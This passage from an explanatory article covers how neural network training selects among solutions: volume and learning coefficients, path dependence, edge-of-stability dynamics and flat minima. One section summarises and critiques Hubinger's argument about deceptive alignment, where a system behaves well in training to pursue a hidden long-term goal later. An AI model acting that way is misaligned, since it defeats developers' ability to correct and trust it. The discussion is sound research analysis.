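Alexander and colleagues studied guess and check on products of matrices, like the earlier 2 × 2 example with one missing entry. They proved that as the hidden layer gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the training data. In a wide layer, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent random terms, and the entries become nearly independent of one another, so fitting the known entries doesn't help predict the missing one. Gradient descent started near zero can still recover the missing entry. Alexander and colleagues also proved that greater depth improves guess and check when the weights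 are suitably normalised. Experiments on ordinary networks have given mixed results.

### How fast low-loss volume shrinks

When weights can take any value, the solutions themselves may have no volume at all, just as a line has no area. One can instead measure the volume V(c) of the weights whose loss is within c of the minimum, and ask how fast it shrinks as c approaches zero. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings can give the same function, describes this with a power law:

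V(c) ∝ c^λ.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the tolerance c is 0.0001. If the loss is w², it stays within the tolerance for w between −0.01 and 0.01, a width of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2, which is ten times larger. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the widths are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second is a hundred times larger. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and a lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

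The learning coefficient λ differs from sharpness. A loss of 100·w² is a hundred times as sharp as w², and its low-loss range is a tenth as wide. But both ranges shrink in the same proportion as the loss threshold is lowered, so λ is 1/2 in each case. In a model with N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upwards like w² in every direction. Directions in which the loss is flatter or doesn't change lower λ. Near a solution of the two-weight problem, λ is 1/2 rather than 1, because moving along the line of solutions leaves the loss at zero.

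The exponent is hard to measure in large networks. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around the trained Pythia 31M shrank at about the rate expected for an exponent of N/2, while other researchers have reported learning coefficients below that limit. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their method may explain the difference, because they measured changes in the network's behaviour instead of its loss and gave less weight to parameter settings far from zero.

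### How more data can switch the preferred solution

Under Bayesian sampling, a large region of weight settings with slightly higher loss can be as likely as a smaller region that fits better. Each weight setting has a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the chance of landing near a particular minimum is proportional to the total of this product over the region around it, known as the minimum's evidence.

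If the lowest loss in a region is L₀ and its volume follows the power law, adding up e^(−nL) over the region gives a total proportional to e^(−nL₀)·n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

F ≈ n·L₀ + λ·ln n.

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term penalises regions that fit the data poorly, and the second penalises regions whose low-loss volume shrinks quickly. Because n grows faster than ln n, fit matters more as data accumulate.

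Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.1 and a learning coefficient of 5, while a complex one has zero loss and a coefficient of 20. Leaving out constants, their free energies are:

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 92 | Simple |
| 1,000 | 135 | 138 | Simple |
| 1,100 | 145 | 140 | Complex |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 184 | Complex |

The switch happens abruptly at about 1,040 examples. At 1,000 examples the simple solution is about 37 times as probable as the complex one, but by 1,100 the complex one is about 140 times as probable. If both solutions had zero loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient would remain more probable, and increasingly so with more data. The formula describes Bayesian sampling, so a particular training run might not switch at the same point. Researchers have still used the learning coefficient to track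 changes in transformers during training.

A similar switch can occur between functions that have to fit every training example. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, approximates a function's average probability after m examples as proportional to P(f)·(1 − error)^m. P(f) is the function's starting probability, and the second factor is the chance that a function with that error rate fits all m examples. If the target starts with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, and a simpler function that is wrong on 10% of inputs starts with 2⁻²⁰, the simpler function is still favoured by about 28 to 1 after 100 examples. The target overtakes it after about 132. For the small yes/no networks, this kind of calculation closely predicted how complex the functions found by training would be.

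### Simplicity or generalisation?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that the volume hypothesis is a poor starting point for an explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the right answers for new inputs, and the training set does not contain those answers. In the experiment with 128 inputs, reversing the right answers for the 64 test inputs would change a network's score from 90% to 10%, although the training data, the weights and every volume would stay the same.

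One explanation starts from simplicity bias. The architecture and the distribution of random weights determine how probable each function is, regardless of the target. If the target is simple, simple functions that fit the training data will tend to generalise, and the volume hypothesis follows. If the answers were reversed, the full target would usually be more complex, and the same bias would lead to mistakes.

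This account is better defined, but it still assumes that the target is simple in the way that networks favour. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this criticism of arguments from simplicity in general. Such arguments give strong guarantees only when the functions that fit the data are also simple by the chosen standard, which is an assumption about the problem. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple in this sense, but it would be circular to use that success to support the assumption and then use the assumption to explain the success.

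Researchers also have to choose how to measure simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured it by compressing a list of a function's outputs in a fixed order, and a pattern that is regular in that order could look random in another. They found that other measures, including the size of the shortest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability, so the result does not depend on one compression method. They left open which measure best captures the regularities in real data.

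## The view that the course of training selects the solution

A third group of researchers looks for an explanation in the order of events in training. Each step starts from the weights left by earlier steps, so what a network learns early can affect what it learns later. Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the details and order of these events. If path dependence is high, the optimiser's formula and the share of weight settings that compute each function are not enough to predict the outcome.

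### Why the order of updates matters

Suppose training takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at the starting weights, w. The first step moves the weights to w − η·g_A, where the gradient for B is no longer g_B. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and multiplying it by a small change in the weights gives the resulting change in the gradient. The new gradient for B is therefore about g_B − η·H_B·g_A, and the second step ends at

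w_AB ≈ w − η·g_A − η·g_B + η²·H_B·g_A.

In the opposite order, the last term is η²·H_A·g_B. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

w_AB − w_BA ≈ η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B).

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the error in this formula shrinks with the cube of the learning rate, as long as the curvature changes smoothly.

Let A be the earlier example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5, and let B have input (1, 0) and answer 3. If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, training on A then B gives weights of (0.75, 1), while B then A gives (0.77, 0.94). The formula predicts this gap of (−0.02, 0.06) exactly, because the Hessian of a linear model with squared error is the same everywhere. For neural networks the formula is approximate, but *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) found that the measured gap was 99% to 100% of the predicted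 one for learning rates up to 0.01.

The formula covers optimisers without memory. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) notes that an optimiser's stored state can add a larger term, proportional to η instead of η². With momentum, for example, the second step repeats a fraction β of the first, which adds η·β·(g_B − g_A) to the gap. Later steps cancel this term because they also repeat the second batch's gradient.

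### When a gap fades and when it grows

If two training runs have slightly different weights but see the same batches, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between their weights by about 1 − η·h, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the gap. The gap shrinks where the loss curves upwards, unless the learning rate is so large that steps overshoot. It persists where the curvature is zero and grows where the loss curves downwards.

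The loss (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a local maximum at w = 0. Near either minimum, the second derivative h is about 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, 50 steps of gradient descent make the gap between two nearby runs about 70,000 times smaller. Near w = 0, h is about −1, and 50 steps make the gap about 117 times larger. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end near opposite minima within about a hundred steps.

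Linear regression has no such humps. If training keeps alternating between A and B, it ends at (3, 1), the only weights that fit both examples, whichever example comes first. Even when many solutions fit, SGD ends at the one nearest its starting weights, whatever the order of the batches. In linear regression, the order has a lasting effect only if the examples contradict each other or training stops early.

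Each of the many thousands of steps in a full run can add a small gap. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) argues that shuffling the data makes these gaps point in random directions, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If a repeated order makes them all point the same way, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps that each add a gap of one unit, the total would be about 100 units with shuffling and 10,000 with the repeated order. Shuffling prevents this steady buildup, but a small random gap can still determine the outcome if a run is near a hump. LeDoux also reports that fixed orders let a network learn an arithmetic task that it failed to learn from shuffled data, which is a striking claim from a single-author preprint.

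The one-step formula predicts less accurately as steps accumulate. Sweeney used it to predict which order of two fine-tuning datasets would give a language model a lower loss on a third. The prediction was right about 98% of the time with one step on each dataset, but about 73% of the time with 20 steps on each. The main tests trained only 1–2% of each language model's weights. In a separate set of trials with the language model Llama, accuracy was 65% after 50 steps on each dataset, where chance is 50%. The case for path dependence over a whole training run therefore needs mechanisms that last longer than a few steps.

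### Simple patterns first

One such mechanism is learning in stages. Refinetti et al. (2023) and Belrose et al. (2024) found that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. An image classifier may first use the average brightness of each pixel, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later more complex patterns. A language model's simplest statistic is how often each token occurs, and the next is which token tends to follow another, called a bigram statistic. A model at the bigram stage might continue "New" with "York" whatever the rest of the sentence says.

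What a network learns first can limit what it learns next, because a feature that already fits the data leaves little error for other features to correct. The size-scaled update rule from Pascanu and colleagues, w ← w − η·|w|·g, illustrates this. Suppose that in the problem w1 + 2·w2 = 5, an early event raises w1 from 0.001 to 0.1 before training continues with very small steps.

| Update rule | Weights at the start | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) |
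|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.001, 0.001) | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent | (0.1, 0.001) | (1.08, 1.96) | 1.08 |
| Size-scaled steps | (0.001, 0.001) | (0.05, 2.48) | 0.05 |
| Size-scaled steps | (0.1, 0.001) | (3.09, 0.95) | 3.09 |

The head start changes the first weight's final value by less than 0.1 under gradient descent but by about 3 under the size-scaled rule, because under that rule the first weight supplies most of the answer before the second can grow. Deep networks can behave similarly even with plain gradient descent. They multiply weights from successive layers, so the gradient for a weight in one layer grows with the weights in the others.

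Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, describe training as a series of sudden acquisitions of reusable computations. In their approximation, the time a network needs to acquire a computation is proportional to

difficulty given what it has already learned ÷ share of examples that need it.

One example is the function x⁸. It may be hard to learn directly, but it is easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring x three times in a row gives x⁸.

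One test of the idea used yes/no functions in which a "child" function builds on the output of a "parent". When questions about the child were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, and the loss curves were more consistent with a shortcut that did not use the parent. The functions were the same in both cases, so the change in learning order came with a change in how networks computed the answer. But the mix of data caused the change in order, so supporters of the previous view could fairly say that the data selected the solution.

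Large language models seem to learn skills in a similar order, with simple skills before the ones built from them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested 91 small tasks on checkpoints from nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. One task was to turn "run" into "running", and a composite task was to turn it into "RUNNING". Copying came first, followed by many simple string operations, and multistep arithmetic came much later. The models mostly learned composite tasks after their components.

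The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned skills averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. This result held when a skill counted as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy on it, but not when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

This result supports only part of the case for path dependence. Later skills may well build on earlier ones, but if every run learns them in nearly the same order, that order cannot explain large differences between runs. Moreover, Liu and colleagues measured when a model could do a task, and two models that learn a task at the same point may still do it differently.

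### How early a run settles into a basin

A basin is a connected region of low loss around a minimum. One way to test whether two trained networks share a basin is to measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. In the example with two minima, the midpoint between 1 and −1 is 0, where the loss is 0.25, so the two solutions lie in different basins.

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues used this test to find out when a training run settles into a basin. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies on different random batches. If the copies had shared enough early training, the loss stayed low all along the line between the final networks. Random differences after the split no longer led to separate basins, even though much of the training remained.

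In 2018, researchers found that curved paths of low loss often connect networks from separate training runs. SGD could apparently drift along such a path from one solution to another, but it rarely does. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) offer an explanation based on the noise from random batches.

Picture a valley with a level floor whose walls get steeper towards one end. Let y be the position along the floor and x the distance from its centre line, with a loss of ½·g(y)·x². Without noise, a point on the centre line stays where it is. Noise keeps knocking it up the walls, where the gradient points mostly back to the centre but also slightly towards the wider end. On average, this gives a force along the floor proportional to

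−T·g′(y)/g(y),

where T is the strength of the noise, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The force is called entropic because it comes from the amount of room on each side and not from a slope in the floor. In this simple model, if the walls curve four times as strongly at one end, the point is half as likely to be there. With ten such pairs of walls, in ten different directions, it is about a thousand times less likely.

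Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and built low-loss paths between them. The loss in the middle of a path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature was higher. They placed networks partway along a path and ran SGD while forcing the weights to stay on it. The networks moved back to the nearest end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as the explanation predicts. Without the constraint, SGD left the path, so the experiment isolates the force but does not reproduce ordinary training.

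They also repeated the test of shared early training. As the shared phase got longer, the loss barrier disappeared before the curvature barrier did. Two copies can therefore tend to stay apart even with no loss barrier between them, which suggests that a run's final region is not completely settled when the loss barrier disappears.

The mechanism brings this view closer to the volume hypothesis, since noise makes training more likely to settle in regions where more weight settings have low loss. The two views still differ on how far training can search. A random sampler can reach any region, but a real run may stay in a less likely one because it arrived there first.

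Networks in different basins can also use the same algorithm. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves a network to another point in weight space but leaves its computation unchanged. Some evidence suggests that basins can matter, however. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which runs that differed only by chance fell into clusters that behaved differently on new data and corresponded to different basins and internal mechanisms.

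### Damage that later training does not repair

A critical period is a stage of development when an animal needs certain experience to develop normally. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye during the first months of life may never see well with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred photographs and later switched to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the networks never became as accurate as those that had seen sharp photographs from the start, even with plenty of further training.

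A single ReLU unit shows one way early data can do permanent damage. Suppose its only weight, w, starts at 1 and its input is always 1. If an early example is mislabeled −1, the gradient is 2, and a learning rate of 0.6 moves w to −0.2. The unit now outputs zero and its gradient is also zero, so correct examples can no longer change w. Large networks have many other units that could take over, and this mechanism may not be why blurred images cause lasting harm.

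### What path dependence implies for a model's goals

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two systems could behave identically in training but pursue different goals afterwards. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) asks which kind of system training would produce, and answers separately for high and low path dependence. Under high path dependence, runs with the same setup can end in networks that generalise very differently. Under low path dependence, similar runs all reach essentially the same simple solution.

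Hubinger saw evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, which suggested high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence was Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling, and grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. But grokking in that example relied on weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, so it is weaker evidence about what training does without one.

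Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Under high path dependence, the result depends on what the system learns first, which is a rough substitute for the intended goal. In one experiment, a system trained on video game levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.

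If training corrects such substitutes before the system understands that it is in training, the system ends up with the intended goal. If that understanding comes first, training could improve the system's performance in two ways. It could make the system aim to do whatever its developers want, or it could turn the substitute into a long-term goal, which would give the system a reason to cooperate for now. Hubinger considers the second change smaller and therefore more likely. After that change, the system would behave equally well in training whatever its long-term goal was, so the gradient would no longer correct that goal. The system's goals would then come from whichever substitutes it happened to learn early.

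Under low path dependence, those early substitutes don't matter, and a general preference for simplicity helps determine the goal. A system with the intended goal built in has to store a full description of it, while a deceptive system needs only some simple long-term goal and can work out how to behave from its knowledge of the world. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favours deception when the intended goal is complex. A preference for fast computation would make deception less likely, because deception takes extra reasoning, but he expects that preference to be weak in systems that generalise well. His best guess is that training favours deception under both high and low path dependence.

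The two cases have different practical consequences. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe several in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* without deciding which case is true.

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety checks midway through training still hold at the end? | Probably | Later changes may overturn them |
| Can early changes to training shape the final system? | Yes, strongly | Much less |
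| Will developers with slightly different methods get similar results? | Perhaps not | Probably |
| Can developers build in a chosen general preference, such as one for small circuits? | Very hard | Perhaps |

One objection is that a single scale from low to high combines properties that may not go together. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether runs that are predictable from their own midpoint are also less predictable from other runs. The findings of Liu and colleagues suggest that they need not be, since if all runs learn skills in the same order, early skills could matter in every run without making the runs differ. Runs that agree despite different random starts might also respond to a deliberate change early in training that would almost never happen by chance.

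A comment on the post also objects that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of machine learning as a whole, so developers may be able to choose how much of it they want. The same comment points out that low path dependence is harder to establish, because it requires showing that two networks behave alike on practically all inputs. A different comment gives evidence for low path dependence. Induction heads, which are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, form at about the same point in training across many model sizes.

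Hubinger's simplicity argument has two forms, and both have problems. The first counts possible goals. Many long-term goals could lead to deception, but there are few ways to have exactly the intended one. However, goals need not be equally likely, just as some functions come from far more weight settings than others. The second form compares the simplest system of each kind, which avoids this problem but assumes that the systems differ mainly in how they store their goals. A deceptive system also needs some way to find the intended goal in its knowledge of the world and act on it, which may offset some or all of its advantage in simplicity.

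The argument from high path dependence relies on a different guess, that the system comes to understand the training process before its goals become accurate. Hubinger considers only one plausible path to each kind of system and calls his account simplified. The experiments he cites compare accuracy, test labels and learned methods in much simpler systems, none of which had the long-term goals his argument concerns.

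## Does SGD settle in flat minima, and do flat minima generalise better?

A popular explanation of why SGD works is that it tends to settle in flat minima and that flat minima generalise better. Either claim could be true without the other. Researchers can test the first by measuring the curvature of the loss where training settles. The second links curvature, which depends on the weights, to accuracy on new data, which depends only on the function the weights compute.

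Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Moving the weights a distance d from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about ½·sharpness·d². A move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 if the sharpness is 2 and by about 0.5 if it is 100.

### Large steps cannot settle in sharp minima

If the curvature a is constant, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from a minimum by 1 − ηa, the same factor that multiplied the gap between two runs in the previous section. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends half as far away as it started. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step ends further away than the last. Gradient descent converges only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20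 here. Momentum with coefficient β raises this limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 38 with β = 0.9.

In the earlier problem, w1 + 2·w2 = 5, every solution has a sharpness of 5, so this limit cannot favour one solution over another. It matters only when some solutions are sharper than others. A simple example is a model that multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, trained on the input 1 with the right answer 1. The loss is

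L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever w1·w2 = 1, and the sharpness at any such point is w1² + w2². The flattest solution with positive weights is (1, 1), with a sharpness of 2, while (5, 0.2) has a sharpness of about 25.

Suppose training starts at (5, 0.21). With very small steps, it ends close to (5, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, that solution is too sharp. The output swings above and below the right answer by growing amounts, and the loss rises from 0.001 to about 8. Then the swings shrink, and after about twenty steps the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8.

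Let r be the output minus the right answer, and η the step size. Each step multiplies the difference w1² − w2² by 1 − η²r². Tiny steps leave this difference almost unchanged, but a large step with a large error shrinks it, which makes the weights closer in size and the nearby solutions flatter. In 2020, Lewkowycz and colleagues saw similar jumps to flatter solutions in neural networks and called them catapults. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues found that training diagonal linear networks by SGD with larger steps could make the error rise steeply while the curvature dropped.

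### The edge of stability

The product model started in a region that was too sharp for its learning rate. Neural networks usually start in flatter regions and become sharper during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured this in networks trained by gradient descent on the full data. In one run, a small network learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked, then began to fall again unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The researchers called this regime the edge of stability and found it in several kinds of image network and in a transformer trained on text.

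Lowering the learning rate raises the limit. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new limit. They also trained a larger image network, VGG, with a close approximation to infinitesimal steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout such a run. With a learning rate of 0.16, whose limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

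Full-batch gradient descent tends to move towards sharper regions, and the step size limits how sharp they can get. The claim that training settles in flat minima therefore needs restating for this case. Nobody has yet explained why sharpness rises. The rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe what holds the sharpness at the limit. Let w̄ be the average position of the weights, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

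∇L(w̄ + x·u) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½·x²·∇S.

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the average position. The second changes sign with x, so it produces the swings and averages out over time. The third doesn't average out, because x² is positive whether x is positive or negative. Since ∇S points towards higher sharpness, a step against the gradient also lowers the sharpness.

The same thing happens in the valley from the previous section, where noise from random batches made a point drift towards the wider end. Large steps can also make the point bounce between the walls, even without randomness.

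When the sharpness is above the limit, the swings grow until they are large enough to push the sharpness back down. The swings then shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again. Averaged over many steps, the downward push cancels the rise. Cohen and colleagues used this balance to calculate how large the swings must be on average. From that they derived the central flow, a smooth path that gradient descent should follow. When there is only one sharp direction, this path follows the loss gradient with the part that would change the sharpness removed.

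Their derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the weights that gradient descent produced, while the path for infinitesimal steps drifted away. The researchers also analysed RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. RMSProp adapts its step sizes to the curvature and also moves towards regions where it can take larger steps.

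More rigorous work covers simpler cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a function and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. They note that simple models such as matrix factorisation often end much further below this limit, as the product model did at 12.8. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same limit by comparing each update with the one before it.

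### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Steps of ordinary size also affect training below the edge of stability. Gradient descent calculates the gradient once per step and then moves in a straight line, although the gradient changes along the way. Infinitesimal steps would follow those changes. Starting from weights w, with gradient g and Hessian H, they would reach about w − η·g + ½·η²·H·g after a time η, while one step of gradient descent with learning rate η reaches w − η·g.

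Adding a penalty to the loss can account for most of this gap. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) shows that gradient descent closely follows the infinitesimal path for

L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient. The penalty's own gradient is ½·η·H·g, so over a time η it adds −½·η²·H·g, which cancels the difference between the two end points. The remaining error in one step is proportional to η³ instead of η².

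For the loss ½w², one step of gradient descent from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 0.9. A path of infinitesimal steps reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the penalised loss.

The penalty discourages steep slopes, which is not quite the same as discouraging sharp minima. At a given height above the floor of a valley, though, sharper walls are also steeper. In the product model, the penalised loss is exactly

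L·(1 + ½·η·(w1² + w2²)),

so at equal loss the penalty is larger where the weights are more unequal. When the loss reaches zero, the penalty disappears too. It therefore affects which solution training approaches but gives no reason to leave one after reaching it.

SGD follows a similar rule for each batch. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), a step on batch B follows

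L_B + (η/4)·‖∇L_B‖².

Averaged over the batches, this penalty combines the squared length of the full gradient with the variance of the batch gradients around it. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −1 for a single weight, the full gradient is 1 and its square is 1. The average of the two batches' squared gradients is 5, and the extra 4 is the variance. SGD therefore also tends to avoid places where the batch gradients differ from each other.

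This description works only while training is stable. Cohen and colleagues found that the gradient-length penalty slightly improved predictions while sharpness was below 2/η, but failed at the edge of stability, where gradient descent departs furthest from the path it would follow with infinitesimal steps. Since ordinary learning rates usually bring full-batch training to the edge, the sharpness penalty from the swings probably explains more about where such runs end up than the gradient-length penalty does.

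### Noise from labels and batches

Random errors in the training answers can keep the weights moving after the model has learned the pattern. Suppose the product model's training answer is randomly 0.5 too high or too low at every step. Then r is 0.5 or −0.5 even at a perfect solution, so the weights keep changing. Each step still multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − η²r². With a learning rate of 0.1, this difference shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average. After 2,000 steps, less than 1% of it should remain, and the weights fluctuate around the flattest solution, (1, 1).

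Ordinary SGD has no noise of this kind if the network can fit every example. At an interpolating solution, every batch has zero gradient, so the weights stop moving however sharp the solution is, as long as it is stable. Batch noise can affect which solution SGD reaches only before the weights stop. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues note that researchers use label noise as a stand-in to isolate the effects of randomness, so results about label noise may not carry over to ordinary training.

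Sharpness under SGD does not settle at a value that anyone can predict from the learning rate and batch size. Still, Cohen and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that larger steps and smaller batches reduce sharpness. They also describe an experiment in which Jastrzębski and colleagues removed all movement along the sharpest direction during SGD. Sharpness then rose more than usual, which suggests that this movement helps limit sharpness, as it does in full-batch training.

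In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) measured the effect of batch size, which is difficult to interpret. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, always with a learning rate of 0.01. They measured the sum of the curvatures in all directions rather than the largest curvature.

| Dataset | Batch size | Sum of curvatures | Test accuracy |
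|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 299 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 826 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 1,659 | 76.6% |

Curvature rose with batch size on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as batch size increased on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it was highest at the middle batch size. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the networks trained with the smallest batches on CIFAR-10 had not finished learning.

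The networks also trained for the same number of passes through the data, so those with batches of 32 took 16 times as many steps as those with batches of 512. In one MNIST run with batches of 32, the sum of curvatures fell from 30.8 after 5 passes to 0.4 after 20. Some of the difference between batch sizes could therefore come from the extra steps.

As a classifier becomes more confident in its correct answers, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss falls. If a linear classifier has a single example with logit z = 5, doubling its weights makes z = 10 and reduces the curvature about 150-fold without changing its answer. Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop late in training for this reason. A flatter minimum can therefore reflect longer training and greater confidence, even when the network gets the same examples right.

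### Why flat minima might generalise

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the first formal argument that flat minima generalise better. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so one can round the weights heavily and store them in fewer digits. For example, to keep the loss within 0.005 of the minimum, a weight can be off by about 0.07 if the curvature is 2, but only by 0.01 if it is 100. The sharper solution therefore needs almost three more binary digits for that weight. A model with a shorter description is in one sense simpler, and simpler models should be less prone to fitting accidents in the data.

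Flat minima may also generalise better because they are less sensitive to small shifts between the training loss and the loss on new data. If the two losses have the same shape but slightly different minima, the trained weights will be slightly off the new minimum, which raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. This is plausible for small shifts, but new data can also change the shape of the valley.

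Keskar and colleagues drew wide attention to the idea that flat minima generalise better in 2017. They found that training with large batches tended to end in sharper minima and to generalise worse than training with small ones. But batch size also changes other things about training, so this correlation between flatness and accuracy did not show that flatness improved accuracy.

### The rescaling objection

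In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the sharpness of a network without changing its function. The product model is the simplest example. It multiplies its input by 1 twice at (1, 1), and by 10 and then 0.1 at (10, 0.1). Both settings give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Larger factors can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp in the same way. Sharpness as usually measured therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

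One reply is that training does not rescale weights arbitrarily. Networks that start with similar weights and train in similar ways may end with weights of similar scale, so a difference in sharpness between them could still be informative. This is reasonable, but it does not support the claim that flatness by itself makes a network generalise. Comparisons between different optimisers or learning rates are also less reliable, because these affect the scale of the weights. In the product model, for example, the larger learning rate led to a flatter solution but exactly the same function.

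Others measure sharpness by changing each weight by a percentage of its own size, so that rescaling no longer matters. Raising both weights by 1% raises their product by about 2% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the loss increases equally. This resolves the objection about rescaling, although other changes to a network's weights may also preserve its function.

Ahmed and colleagues aim for a measure that stays the same under any smooth change of this sort. They use the Fisher information matrix, G, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's predictions. Their measure is the sum of the diagonal entries of G⁻¹·H, where H is the Hessian. Roughly, it compares the curvature of the loss with the sensitivity of the predictions, and at a minimum, rescaling affects both in the same way.

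A measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still not be useful for predicting generalisation. With squared error, if one computes G from the training inputs, G and H are equal at every exact fit, so the measure only counts the directions in which the training predictions can change. In the problem w1 + 2·w2 = 5, it would be 1 for both (1, 2) and (5/3, 5/3), although they predict different outputs for new inputs. This calculation leaves out the direction that doesn't change the prediction, because G has no inverse there. The experiments used a classification loss, for which G and H can differ.

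The experiments do not show that the new measure has much advantage over ordinary curvature either. On MNIST, it was about 500 times the sum of curvatures for every batch size, so it carried almost the same information. On CIFAR-10, the largest learning rate gave the lowest value of the measure but an accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 80.7% for a learning rate of 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also acknowledge that the approximation that was feasible to compute is not fully independent of rescaling.

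The preprint's theory also has problems. In its main formula, the error on new data falls as the new measure of sharpness rises, which contradicts the text. Its argument that SGD prefers minima where this measure is low relies, as the preprint acknowledges, on a preference based on the ordinary Hessian, so the rescaling objection still applies to this argument.

### What happens when training seeks flatness

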